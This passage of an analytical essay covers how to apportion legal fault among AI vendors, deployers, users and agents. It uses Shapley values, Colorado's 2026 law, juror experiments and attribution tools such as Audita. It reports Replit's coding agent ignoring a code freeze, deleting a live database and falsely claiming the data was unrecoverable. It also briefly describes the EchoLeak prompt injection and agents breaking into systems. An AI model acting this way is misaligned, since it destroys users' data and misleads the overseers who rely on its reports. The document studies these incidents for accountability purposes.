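If the vendor had supplied a fair score, 300 of the 400 applicants would have kept their interviews. If the employer had lowered the cut-off, 200 would have. Adding up each party's degrees of responsibility over the 400 applicants gives the same two figures. They total 500 because 100 applicants would have been helped by either change and are counted twice. The Shapley value splits those 100 equally, which makes the vendor responsible for 250 lost interviews and the employer for 150.

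The analysis so far compares what each party did with what it could lawfully have done: the vendor could have supplied a fair score, and the employer could have set a justified cut-off. The baseline could instead be that the vendor sold no software, or the employer used none, and recruiters read every application. The table illustrates the result for each combination, assuming that recruiters would have rejected the same 600.

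| Vendor's alternative | Employer's alternative | Interviews the vendor could have saved alone | Interviews the employer could have saved alone | Shapley value, vendor and employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair score | Lower cut-off | 300 | 200 | 62.5% and 37.5% |
| No software | No software | 400 | 400 | 50% and 50% |
| Fair score | No software | 300 | 400 | 37.5% and 62.5% |
| No software | Lower cut-off | 400 | 200 | 75% and 25% |

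The vendor's share of the fault ranges from 37.5% to 75%, even though the software, the cut-off and the applicants stay the same. A party is assigned less fault if the modeller compares it with a careful version of itself but compares the other party with a version that was not involved. Each side's expert can therefore be expected to propose the comparisons that favour their side, and the arithmetic provides no grounds for rejecting them.

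Selling or using screening software is lawful, so a party's fault lies in how it built or used the software. Courts usually ask what would have happened if the defendant had met its obligations, which is a legal reason to use a fair score and a lower cut-off as the basis for comparison. Comparing with "no software" better answers a different question, whether people over 40 were better off before employers adopted the tool. That answer also depends on the recruiters. If they were prejudiced and would have rejected 800 of the 1,000 themselves, this comparison would attribute only 200 lost interviews to the tool, and the recruiters' prejudice would make the vendor look better.

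The lawful alternative also has to be specific, because there are many fair ways to score an applicant and many defensible cut-offs, and each saves a different number of interviews. The cut-off affects how much harm the vendor's score does, too. With the lower cut-off, a fair score would have saved 200 interviews instead of 300, so the developer's share of the fault for the same product could differ at every employer.

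### Colorado's rule of relative fault

Colorado has legislated on how to divide fault between developers and deployers. On 14 May 2026, its governor signed a replacement for the state's 2024 AI act, which had never taken effect (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 and covers technology that materially influences decisions about employment, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) contrasts this with California's new rules, which cover only tools that substantially replace human decision-making. A score that a recruiter reads before deciding could therefore be covered in Colorado but not in California.

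Section 6-1-1707 of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires courts hearing lawsuits under the state's anti-discrimination laws to allocate fault among developers and deployers "based on their relative fault for the violation". It creates no joint and several liability beyond what existing law permits. A different bill before the legislature would have made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable. Section 6-1-1707 would not govern Mobley's federal claims or any rejection before 2027.

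A developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the technology in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. Suppose the vendor in the example had sold its score only as an aid for sorting applications, and the employer had decided on its own to use it as a hard cut-off. The vendor would owe nothing under this section, even though a fair score would have saved 300 interviews. Causal dependence is the same as in the original example, so a formal measure would need this limit as a separate input.

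The act does not define "relative fault", but a measure of responsibility could still help a court. It could estimate how many rejections each party would have prevented by acting lawfully, identify the rejections that happened only because both parties failed, and show how much each party's share depends on the alternatives chosen for comparison. The words "for the violation" suggest comparing each party's conduct with lawful conduct, rather than with using no software. But the measure cannot determine which cut-off was lawful, or whether a vendor that hid a known bias is more at fault than an employer that never checked for one. The 2024 act would have given courts a standard for judging this by requiring both parties to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. Krieg DeVault points out that the new law drops that duty.

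The remaining duties concern information. Developers must tell deployers about a system's intended uses and known limitations, which would help to establish what an employer knew when it set a cut-off. Both must keep records for at least three years. The examples listed for deployers include version numbers and change logs, but not the individual scores or cut-offs needed to rebuild the table above for a real employer.

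Fault can be divided between developer and deployer only if the technology "materially influenced" the decision. Under the act, its output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring" or otherwise altering how someone makes the decision. Requiring an effect on the outcome resembles a but-for test, but the listed examples are broader and could cover the 600 applicants whom the tool scored and rejected but who would have failed anyway.

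Draft rules from October 2026 would presume that the software's output materially influenced a decision if the output concerned the applicant, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision was consistent with it. Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, that this "conflates correlation with causation". In the example, the objection holds for 600 of the 1,000 people. But a presumption only determines who must produce evidence, and the employer has the records.

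Employers could rebut the presumption by showing, among other things, that they had consistently applied a hard cut-off. AFSA (2026) had asked for this rebuttal in lending, with a minimum credit score as an example. It makes sense when the cut-off concerns something the software did not produce, such as a required licence. But if the cut-off applies to the software's own score, applying it consistently confirms the presumption, because every rejection then depended on that score.

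The attorney general has agreed not to enforce the law for now. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* describes a court order that bars enforcement until 14 days after a ruling on an injunction that Elon Musk's company xAI plans to seek. The agreement binds the attorney general, but § 6-1-1707 applies in discrimination lawsuits under existing law, so courts may have to allocate fault sooner.

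Colorado courts may also have to divide fault between developer and deployer more often than courts elsewhere. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, leave this division out of their experiment on mock jurors because, they say, two companies can settle it by contract. In Colorado, a contract term that shifts liability for a company's own discriminatory acts onto its business partner will generally be void. A vendor and an employer can still buy insurance or settle, but neither can use its bargaining power to shift its share of the liability to the other in advance.

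## A coding agent deletes a company's data: the AI system as a fourth party

Hiring software scores applicants, and an employer decides what to do with the scores. A coding agent writes programs and runs commands itself, and it can change or delete data. Replit's platform lets people build software by describing what they want. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of a business that was trying it out. A causal model of that incident needs a variable for what the agent did, but including one doesn't settle whether the agent can also take a share of the blame.

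### Nine days with Replit's agent

The user was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. He was building an app for the community and posting his progress on social media. By the eighth day he had learned to watch for unrequested changes, overwritten code, invented data and false statements, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. He declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. SaaStr says the agent kept making changes despite repeated instructions, including eleven warnings in capital letters. On the ninth day, Lemkin discovered that it had deleted a database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

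The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. This was false, and he recovered it himself, as Fortune (2025) reports. Accounts of the damage conflict. The OECD incident monitor's entry *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to permanent data loss. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work, but SaaStr gives a similar figure for the time he had spent with the agent before the deletion.

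Replit accepted the main facts. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on 20 July that the agent had deleted production data while working in development, which was "unacceptable and should never be possible". According to NDTV, he promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. Heise online reports that Replit at the time used a single database for previewing, testing and running an app. The company began separating test data from live data that weekend. It also announced better ways to restore data and a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

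### Four parties and their choices

Replit was both the agent's developer and its deployer, and Lemkin was the user. Another company developed the language model inside the agent. Replit (2025) announced in May that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.0 now powered the agent, but this does not establish which model ran in Lemkin's sessions two months later.

| Party | What could have been different |
|---|---|
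| Lemkin | He could have stopped using the agent during the freeze, or kept the live records elsewhere. |
| Replit | It could have kept live data out of the agent's reach, or built a freeze that the agent could not override. |
| Model supplier | It could have trained the model to follow prohibitions more reliably. |
| Agent | It could have asked before running the command. |

The following figures are illustrations and not findings about anyone involved. Let L be 1 if Lemkin kept using the agent during the freeze, R be 1 if Replit gave it access to live data, M be 1 if the supplier's model was prone to ignore prohibitions, and A be 1 if the agent ran the command. If changing any one of these would have saved the database, the equation for the deletion is

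D = min(L, R, M, A)

All four parties have a degree of responsibility of 1, and the Shapley value gives each a quarter of the harm. If the modeller leaves the agent out of the list of parties, Lemkin, Replit and the supplier get a third each. If Replit has to answer for its agent, Replit gets half and the other two get a quarter each. So listing the agent as a separate party reduces at least one other party's share under the Shapley value. The degree of responsibility avoids this problem, because adding the agent's action lowers nobody else's score.

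A separate share of responsibility for the agent is also hard to defend because its action depended on the other three parties' choices. The model, the access that Replit gave it and Lemkin's requests together produced the command. The agent is closer to a tool than to another responsible party, although, unlike most tools, it chooses between courses of action.

The scores also depend on which outcome is being assessed. Lemkin told Fortune that if he had known more about AI at the time, "the same things would have happened", but he would have challenged the agent's claim that the data was gone. If he is right, his trust in that claim has a degree of 0 for the deletion and possibly 1 for the delay in recovering the data. He could have checked the claim in Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes as saying that a rollback covered database changes. According to SaaStr, the agent could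 not check the claim because Replit had not given it access to internal documentation on backups.

Lemkin and Replit differ more clearly in what they knew than in what they caused. Replit knew that its apps used one database, whereas Lemkin says this never occurred to him. But he did know by the eighth day that the agent made changes he had not requested, so he had some reason to expect trouble. According to SaaStr, he could not have enforced the freeze himself on Replit's platform, so he could either give the agent instructions it might ignore or not use it at all.

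### Which logs each claim needs

Most of the public information about why the agent deleted the data comes from the agent itself. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, it answered that it had "panicked instead of thinking", and SaaStr repeats the claim that it panicked after seeing empty query results. But a language model generates such an explanation afterward from the text of the conversation, and the explanation may be unrelated to what led the agent to issue the command that deleted the data.

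*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan, offers a more careful way to look for causes. It distinguishes three kinds:

- System factors are features that the agent brings to every task. They include its training, the developer's standing instructions and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools.
- Contextual factors belong to the particular use: how the user defined the task, which tools the agent had and what information it could reach.
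- Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose a suitable action or carry it out. The term describes behaviour and does not imply a human-like mind.

Each factor is a hypothesis, and the framework links it to the records investigators could use to test it. The table applies the framework to the Replit incident.

| Possible cause | Kind of factor | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
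| The agent had access to live data that it did not need. | Contextual | Its access rights, and the state of the database before and after |
| The scaffolding dropped Lemkin's warnings from the text it sent to the model. | System | Logs of what went into and out of each component |
| The model received the warnings but acted against them. | Cognitive | The model's full input, its reasoning trace and its commands |
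| The model misread an empty query result as a fault. | Cognitive | The database's replies, the reasoning trace and timestamps |
| Training had rewarded finishing tasks over stopping to ask. | System | Training records, change logs and tests of the same version |
| The agent had no information about restoring data. | Contextual | The documents and tools available to it |

The second and third rows matter most for dividing blame between Replit and the model supplier. Lemkin had worked for more than 100 hours, so the scaffolding may have shortened the conversation before passing it to the model. If it cut the warnings, the model could not have obeyed them, and the failure was Replit's. If the model did receive the warnings, more of the blame may fall on the supplier. Lemkin's screenshots don't show which happened, because they record what he typed and not what the model received.

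Investigators faced a similar lack of information in 2025 with EchoLeak, a security flaw that let hidden instructions in an email make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, the public notices did not show whether the model had failed to distinguish the instructions from a trusted request, or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway.

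Reasoning traces, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it acts, are relevant to all three kinds of factor. They are better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, but according to the framework, they do not always reflect the reasoning behind a model's final action. A trace that mentions the freeze would show that the warning had reached the model, though the lack of a mention would prove little.

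The records may also be deleted before anyone asks for them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* reports that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some approved business customers of Anthropic and OpenAI can arrange for the companies to store nothing. If a user sues three months after an incident, the supplier could already have deleted, in good faith, the best evidence about its model.

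The framework does not assign responsibility, and its categories do not correspond to parties. For example, excessive access counts as a contextual factor whether a user hands over a password or a platform grants access by default. An investigator can ignore that difference when deciding what to fix, but a court has to consider it when deciding who is responsible.

### Why replaying the agent gives a probability

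An engineer can try to answer but-for questions by restarting a coding agent from a saved point and changing one thing, but the agent may behave differently each time even if nothing changes.

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how often it picks unlikely ones. An early difference in wording can lead to a different plan and then a different command. To reconstruct an incident, an investigator therefore needs the exact version of the model, its settings and the seed, which is the number that starts the sequence of random choices. For an agent, the investigator also needs the files, tools and database as they were at the time.

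Suppose an investigator has all of this and runs the session 1,000 times from just before the deletion, then repeats this with one change at a time. The numbers are invented.

| Change | Runs that end in deletion | Chance that the change would have prevented the actual deletion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | |
| One more warning | 240 | 20% to 100% |
| A different model | 100 | 67% to 100% |
| No access to live data | 0 | 100% |

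With a different model, deletions fall from 300 to 100, so the change prevents at least 200 of the original 300, or 67%. As with the chatbot safeguard, the true chance of prevention could be higher, because the change may also cause some new deletions. The supplier's expected degree of responsibility is therefore at least 0.67, but no number of runs can show whether the different model would have prevented the one deletion that happened to Lemkin.

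More runs reduce sampling error. Three deletions in ten runs are consistent with a true deletion rate of about 7% to 65%, while 300 in 1,000 runs narrow that range to about 27% to 33%.

An investigator could try to get a single answer by reusing the original seed, which reproduces the original deletion if the system is fully repeatable. But adding a warning changes the probabilities the model calculates, so the same random numbers pick out different words. The new run might end safely only because of how the software happens to convert random numbers into text, and it would be odd for a company's liability to depend on that.

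The last row of the table needs no replay, because an agent without access to live data can't delete it, whatever text it generates. Claims about Replit's choice of database therefore have a much firmer basis than claims about the model's training or Lemkin's wording. Masad described separating the databases as a way to prevent such deletions "categorically", but this works only if the separation stays complete. Replit (2026) announced in February that its agent could view and query production data. That access could allow deletions unless the agent is limited to queries that can't change the data.

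Even if the agent deleted data in only one replay out of 1,000, the command it actually ran would still have a degree of responsibility of 1. The deletion rate matters for blame, because it indicates what Replit and the model supplier could have learned from testing.

### When one company holds every role

Nguyen and colleagues note in their study of mock jurors that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems in 2026. In July, Anthropic published an account of three real-world incidents during its cybersecurity evaluations. In September, a United Nations scientific panel published a brief on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

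A company that tests its own agent is the developer, deployer and user at once. If its training of the agent, its choice of test environment and its supervision were all but-for causes of a break-in, each has a degree of responsibility of 1, but no other company or customer shares the blame unless the organisation that suffered the break-in was also careless. The measure could still help managers compare different teams' decisions, as a blameless review also does.

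The evidence is easier to assemble than in Lemkin's case because one company holds the model, settings and logs. It can replay the incident without anyone else's permission, but outsiders depend on the company to disclose which choices it tested and what it found.

Because only one company is involved, the effect of giving the agent a share of responsibility is also easy to see. Suppose the modeller lists the company's three choices and the agent's own action, and gives each a quarter. The company's total falls from 100% to 75%, although it built the agent, gave it the task and was supposed to be watching it.

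### Whether an AI system can deserve blame

Replit's agent apologised for the deletion, but that does not settle whether anyone should have accepted the apology. The agent called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part" and, when Lemkin asked it to rate the damage as a data catastrophe, gave a score of 95 out of 100.

Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can only be a cause. Nguyen and colleagues point out that, under current American tort law, a court also has to trace responsibility for the system's actions to a person or a company.

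Others think responsibility can't always be traced this way. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn from experience create a "responsibility gap", because their makers may be unable to predict or control what they do. It then seems unfair to blame the makers and pointless to blame the machine. This argument is stronger for the agent's particular command than for the incident as a whole. Perhaps nobody at Replit could have predicted that command, but an engineer could predict that an unreliable agent with access to live data would eventually damage it.

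A third approach compares the agent to an employee, whose employer is generally responsible for the employee's whole share of fault. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, the jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer, and the court treated the employer as responsible for the combined 64%. A jury could similarly find that an agent had acted badly and leave its deployer to pay. The agent's conduct would help determine the deployer's share, without any claim that the agent deserves anything. The comparison is imperfect, since an employee can also be sued, dismissed or prosecuted.

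Some AI systems could arguably also deserve blame themselves. People blame companies, which have no feelings either, because a company can understand a complaint, change its conduct and pay. An agent that kept a lasting record of its mistakes, controlled money and reliably changed its behaviour in response to criticism would have some of the same abilities. Someone who thinks blame requires consciousness or free will would still object, and might say that blaming a company is shorthand for blaming people.

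Replit's agent is a weak candidate for responsibility even on the more generous view. An apology normally commits the person who makes it to do better, but the agent could not commit its later sessions or other users' copies to doing better. Masad's promises were the ones that mattered, because he could have the databases separated.

Giving AI systems assets or insurance, as Lima and Cha propose, could compensate a victim without settling whether the agent deserved blame. Whoever funded the assets or insurance would bear the cost.

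### Mock jurors who blamed the AI

Jurors may blame an AI system regardless of what philosophers conclude. Nguyen and colleagues tested this in a November 2026 experiment with 199 American participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Each participant judged two of four invented cases: a scam that used a cloned voice, a dangerous weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data.

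The data-loss case resembles what happened to Lemkin. An electronics store owner and a restaurant owner share a server. The store owner manages the server, ignores two emails recommending backups and does not label the files. The restaurant owner gives an AI agent the password and asks it to fix a slow website, without mentioning the other business. The agent finds the server full, assumes that old orders no longer matter and deletes them without asking. Most of the orders belong to the store, which loses $100,000.

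Participants first learned three tests for legally relevant fault: a lack of reasonable care, but-for causation and foreseeability. They then divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. In the second phase, the researchers told them that the AI system was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault among the other three. A third phase tested how apportionment doctrines affected their answers.

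Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks for both cases, 69 (36%) assigned the AI system some fault in at least one. Participants assigned it fault in 37% of the records for the data-loss case but only 10% of those for the weight-loss plan, where the deployer had not contributed to the harm. One participant assigned the agent 65% of the fault for the lost data because it had deleted the files "without checking with anyone first". Another assigned it 35% but added that it could act only within limits set by the deployer. Participants who attributed more mental abilities to AI systems in general were barely more likely to assign fault to the ones in the cases.

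The table shows two possible answers to where the AI system's share should go in the manuscript case when the system can't bear fault, and what one participant did.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First allocation | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Deployer takes the AI system's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | 0% |
| Everyone's share rises in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | 0% |
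| What the participant did | 25% | 30% | 45% | 0% |

Nguyen and colleagues say that blame "leaks" when the victim or the user ends up with more blame than they should under a chosen standard. Under the standard that the deployer should take the AI system's whole share, blame leaked in 71 of 97 records (73%). Under the standard that everyone's share should rise in proportion, it leaked in 26 of 95 (27%), excluding two records in which the AI system got all the fault. For the participant in the table, the victim's share rose by 15 percentage points. In a state that reduces damages in proportion to fault, that would cost the victim $15,000 of a $100,000 loss.

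The 73% figure depends on the view that a deployer should answer for everything its AI system does. Someone who rejects that view could regard many of those participants as consistent, since they kept the proportions between the other parties the same. The records behind the lower figure are harder to regard as consistent, because the deployer's fault fell relative to that of the victim or the user. But the experiment had no group that simply divided the fault twice, so some of the shift could come from people changing their minds.

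Lemkin would be in a worse position than the store owner, because he was the user and also represented the business that lost its data. Blame that shifted to either the user or the victim would reduce what SaaStr could recover.

The experiment also tested whether participants' judgements about the facts predicted how they divided the fault. Participants said whether each party had contributed to the harm, whether it should have prevented it and whether it could have. When two parties had both contributed unintentionally, the one with more of the duties and abilities to prevent the harm received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons. But when two parties had the same profile, their shares were within 10 percentage points of each other in only 37% of comparisons. Adding duty and ability to a causal model may therefore be enough to rank the parties as jurors would, but not to predict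 the percentage of fault each would receive.

### How much autonomy matters

Carro and Lagnado ran five experiments with British and American participants to study how blame changes with the amount of freedom an AI system has. In most versions, a user gives an AI system an instruction, and the system then hacks into bank accounts. Participants rated each party separately from 0 to 100, so they could give more than one party a high score.

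In the first experiment, the user asked the AI system to generate money, and the system chose to hack the accounts. The 50 participants gave the system an average blame rating of 78 and the user 45. The second experiment varied who made the decisions.

| Who chose what | AI system, cause | User, cause | AI system, blame | User, blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the hacking | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
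| User chose the goal, AI system chose the hacking | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| AI system chose both | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

Letting the AI system choose how to reach the goal reversed the ranking. Letting it choose the goal as well made no significant difference.

The first row is a problem for measures based only on dependence. Participants also rated how likely the loss would have been without each party. When the user ordered the hacking, these ratings did not differ significantly between the user and the AI system, so participants thought the outcome depended on both to a similar extent. Yet they rated the user as much more of a cause. A degree of responsibility would not capture the reason for this difference, which Carro and Lagnado think was the AI system's lack of autonomy.

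The third experiment swapped the roles, so that the AI system gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. Participants gave a human who chose to hack the accounts an average blame rating of about 94, compared with 74 for an AI system that made the same choice. When the hacker was only following orders, the average was 87 for the human and 47 for the AI system. People may assume that a human can refuse an order more easily than software can.

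In the fourth experiment, the scenario included a developer that had either ignored a safety test or never run one. Participants judged the developer much the same in both versions. Including the developer lowered their ratings of the user but barely changed their ratings of the AI system. This conflicts with the worry that people will blame an autonomous system instead of its makers.

The fifth experiment split the AI system into a language model, which planned the hacking, and an agentic tool, which carried it out. Where the system had chosen the hacking, the tool scored 79 for blame and the language model 70. The user's average fell to 28, from 50 when the system was a single unit, although the user had done nothing different. This suggests that in the Replit case, describing the agent in more detail could change how jurors judge Lemkin, much as adding variables changed the operator's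 score in the Tempe models. Based on these ratings, the company that supplied the action-taking part would receive slightly more blame than the one that supplied the model.

The AI systems in these experiments received far more blame than most of those in the mock-juror study. One likely reason is that Nguyen and colleagues taught participants legal tests and then had them divide a fixed total. Carro and Lagnado did neither, and they described a deliberate crime instead of an accident. Earlier studies also conflict. In some, people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, while in another they blamed the human more when both had made mistakes.

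Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes. None of these experiments tested that situation, because no user in Carro and Lagnado's scenarios had forbidden what the AI system went on to do.

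## Two systems that compute responsibility from records

After Replit's coding agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database, his screenshots could not show whether the language model had received his warnings. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes software that would record such facts as they happen and calculate each participant's degree of responsibility from them. *Causal Liability in Autonomous Systems* (Aryan, Chockler and Mousavi) proposes a formula for dividing the cost of a failure among the companies that supplied a machine's parts. Both methods need someone to write down in advance what each participant or part is supposed to do.

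### How Audita reaches a verdict

Du and Chen designed Audita for groups of AI agents, robots and human supervisors that send one another commands, as in an automated factory. It works in five steps.

1. It records every command with its author's digital signature, the earlier messages that prompted it and the effect the author intends. At regular intervals it publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the record, so anyone can detect a later forgery or deletion.
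2. After an accident, the operator defines the outcome as a condition that software can check, such as a robot coming within half a metre of a person. Audita then discards every command whose effect never reached that outcome. If a supervisor stopped a robot before it could obey a dangerous order, that order drops out.
3. It grades the remaining commands with the 2015 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition and the matching form of Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. A command that somebody had a duty to send but did not send also counts as a possible cause.
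4. It reruns the episode without each alleged cause and reports the cause only if the risk of the outcome falls by a preset margin.
5. It reports, for each participant, which duties applied, which of them the participant breached, its degree of responsibility and how serious the harm was.

The last step matters because the degrees alone can mislead. In one scenario, two planning programs each order a dangerous movement, a dispatcher passes the order on and a robot carries it out. Either planner's order would have been enough, so each planner has a degree of 1/2. The dispatcher and the robot were indispensable, so each has a degree of 1. They score twice as high as the planners even though they only followed orders. Audita labels them "conduits", but it does so through a check separate from the formula.

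In another scenario, a sensor detects a person entering the work area. A supervisor has a duty to order a halt but does not, so the robot continues with an earlier command that broke no rule. The missing halt and the earlier command both have a degree of responsibility of 1, but Audita identifies a breach only by the supervisor. The four-failure model of the Tempe crash had no input for rules or duties, so it could not distinguish between the parties.

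The separate finding on breach also protects honest participants from being framed. An attacker can program its agent to send a harmful command whenever a particular colleague's message arrives. The harm then does depend on the colleague's message, and signing the records doesn't change that. Du and Chen simulated 600 incidents with such attacks. The innocent party had a degree of 1 every time, but Audita never found it culpable, because Audita finds a party culpable only if there is a breach in that party's own signed conduct.

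### Results on live failures and simulated accidents

The live test used maths word problems instead of factories. Six language models worked through the problems: a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combined their answers, and a verifier. Du and Chen planted faults in some runs, then measured how far each method's degrees of responsibility were from the correct ones, with 0 as a perfect match.

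| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Language model that reads the log and names a culprit | 0.589 |
| Changing one message at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| Audita with duties and the answers to the maths problems | 0.170 |
| Audita with duties but without the answers | 0.159 |

Without duties, Audita did no better than changing one message at a time, and much worse than the Shapley value. So its advantage over those methods came from the duties, not from its more sophisticated definition of causation. In 138 of the 145 failures, a solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible, because the aggregator had a duty that would have stopped the solver's mistake. Audita lost its lead over the Shapley value with the smallest language model tested, where its error was 0.111, compared with 0.041 for the Shapley value.

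Audita did slightly better without the answers to the maths problems because a solver can follow every rule, reason consistently and still be wrong. When given the answers, Audita counts such an error as a breach, but the scoring counts it as an honest error. Du and Chen prove that where honest errors occur, no test based only on the record can both clear everyone who followed their duties and catch everyone whose wrong answer caused the harm.

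For physical accidents, Du and Chen built CulpaBench, a benchmark that simulates incidents in a factory with several robots. They based its scenarios on 42 public records of robot accidents, mainly from US workplace safety agencies. Audita matched the correct degrees of responsibility exactly in all five main types of scenario. Language-model judges had an average error of 0.30 to 0.34, and the Shapley value had an average error of 0.45.

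The judges did worst when nobody was to blame. In 300 simulated accidents with purely external causes, Audita blamed no one, while the judges named a culprit every time, even though the prompt allowed "none" as an answer. In another 74 incidents, a robot hit a worker during maintenance because nobody had ordered it to stop. The judges blamed an innocent party in 67% to 100% of runs unless the list of candidates included the one that had failed to give the order. The main judge was Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, so newer models may do better. Still, the result is a reason to ask a language model whether any of the candidates caused an accident before asking which one did.

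None of the 42 accident records involved overdetermination, and this matters more for measures of responsibility than Audita's perfect score. Wherever several things went wrong, every failure was necessary for the accident, so the formula gives each one a degree of 1. Du and Chen took their overdetermined scenario from legal theory because, in their view, a graded measure has to handle it. If these records are typical, the formula's partial scores will seldom help after a real robot accident.

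### Where the correct answers come from

Audita's perfect score on CulpaBench means that its answers matched those of a second program, which Du and Chen used to calculate the correct answers. That program reruns the simulated factory, applies Chockler and Halpern's formula to the results, and then sets the score of anyone who breached no duty to 0. Because Du and Chen wrote it separately from Audita, comparing the two programs' answers could reveal programming mistakes. The comparison revealed one in an early version of Audita, which treated all halt commands as harmless, although a badly timed halt can cause a collision.

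The comparison cannot show that the formula measures responsibility correctly. If an accident required two failures, the formula gives each a degree of 1 and the Shapley value gives each 1/2. If either method's values are treated as the correct answers, the other method has a total error of 1. The live test has the same problem, because its correct answers include the duties that Audita without duties leaves out.

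A test of the definition would need answers from people who had not used it, such as investigators or jurors. Audita's results do not show, for example, whether its report on the Florida Tesla crash would have seemed right to the jury.

Du and Chen also tested how much the results depend on the duties by changing only the standard of conduct. The degrees of responsibility stayed the same, but findings of culpability flipped in 69.8% of cases. They conclude that a verdict should always be reported with the standard behind it, and they intend the verdict to inform legal judgement, not replace it.

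In the Tempe crash, Audita's findings would depend on the list of duties it was given. If the list had come from Uber's rulebook for operators, which banned phone use, Audita would probably have found the operator culpable and Uber only a cause. Adding a duty for Uber to review the camera footage each week would have made Uber culpable too. The company that runs a system is the obvious one to write such a list, and it has an interest in giving itself few duties.

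### Complete records and repeatable systems

Audita's guarantees depend on three assumptions: participants influence one another only through recorded messages, the system can repeat a run exactly, and nobody steals a signing key.

Du and Chen tested the first assumption by moving 31% of the coordination in their simulation outside the record. Audita then missed 0.157 of the responsibility but never assigned anyone too much. That kind of error is fairly safe in a factory, but in the incidents examined so far, many important decisions happened outside any exchange of commands. A log of messages between Uber's car and its operator, for example, would not contain the managers' decision to remove the second operator. A system like Audita could therefore measure the operator's responsibility accurately and miss the managers' entirely.

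Deliberate tampering is easier to handle. When Du and Chen forged messages in an unsigned copy of the record, the forgeries framed an innocent party in all 450 trials, while the verdict from the signed record did not change. If someone deletes a message, Audita reports a range for the degree of responsibility. For example, if two commands were each enough to cause an accident and someone deletes one, whoever issued the other has a degree "between 1/2 and 1", because the remaining evidence no longer rules out that their command was the only cause.

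Repeating a run exactly is harder. Even with the same model, settings and random seed, an investigator has to run one replay at a time on an otherwise idle server, because processing several requests together changes how the computer rounds its calculations. Commercial AI services normally do process many requests together, so for these Audita runs many replays and reports a statistical result, along with a score for how closely the replays followed the original.

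Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found that a run restored from a seemingly perfect copy of a saved state may not repeat the original run. They saved 24 states of a simulated task in which software tools failed at random, then restored each one using the original seed. The copies matched the saved states byte for byte, but 9 of the 24 restored runs diverged from the originals when tools failed 5% of the time, and 20 did when tools failed 20% of the time.

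The saved states lacked the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that too, every run matched. An investigator could easily have missed the problem, because five copies of the same state always agreed with one another and only a comparison with the original run exposed it. The final result of the task was the same in every case, so the mismatch could affect a claim about which step led to the outcome, but not a claim about the outcome alone. The experiment did not involve a language model, whose randomness would be another source of differences.

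### Finding the faulty agent from a log

Most tools for explaining failures in groups of AI agents read the log without rerunning any part of the task. The standard test for them is Who&When, introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). A method is given the log of a failed task and has to name the agent responsible and the step at which it made the decisive error. According to *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026), Who&When contains 126 automatically generated logs, averaging about 9 steps, and 58 hand-crafted ones, averaging about 52.

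In 2025, the best methods named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. Scores have since risen considerably. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked recent models directly for the answer. In *BLADE*, Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) had a model first examine how each agent used information from the others and then name a culprit. The table gives percentages of correct answers, all from October 2026.

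| Method | Agent, generated logs | Step, generated logs | Agent, hand-crafted logs | Step, hand-crafted logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
| BLADE | 66.7 | 54.0 | 58.6 | 31.0 |

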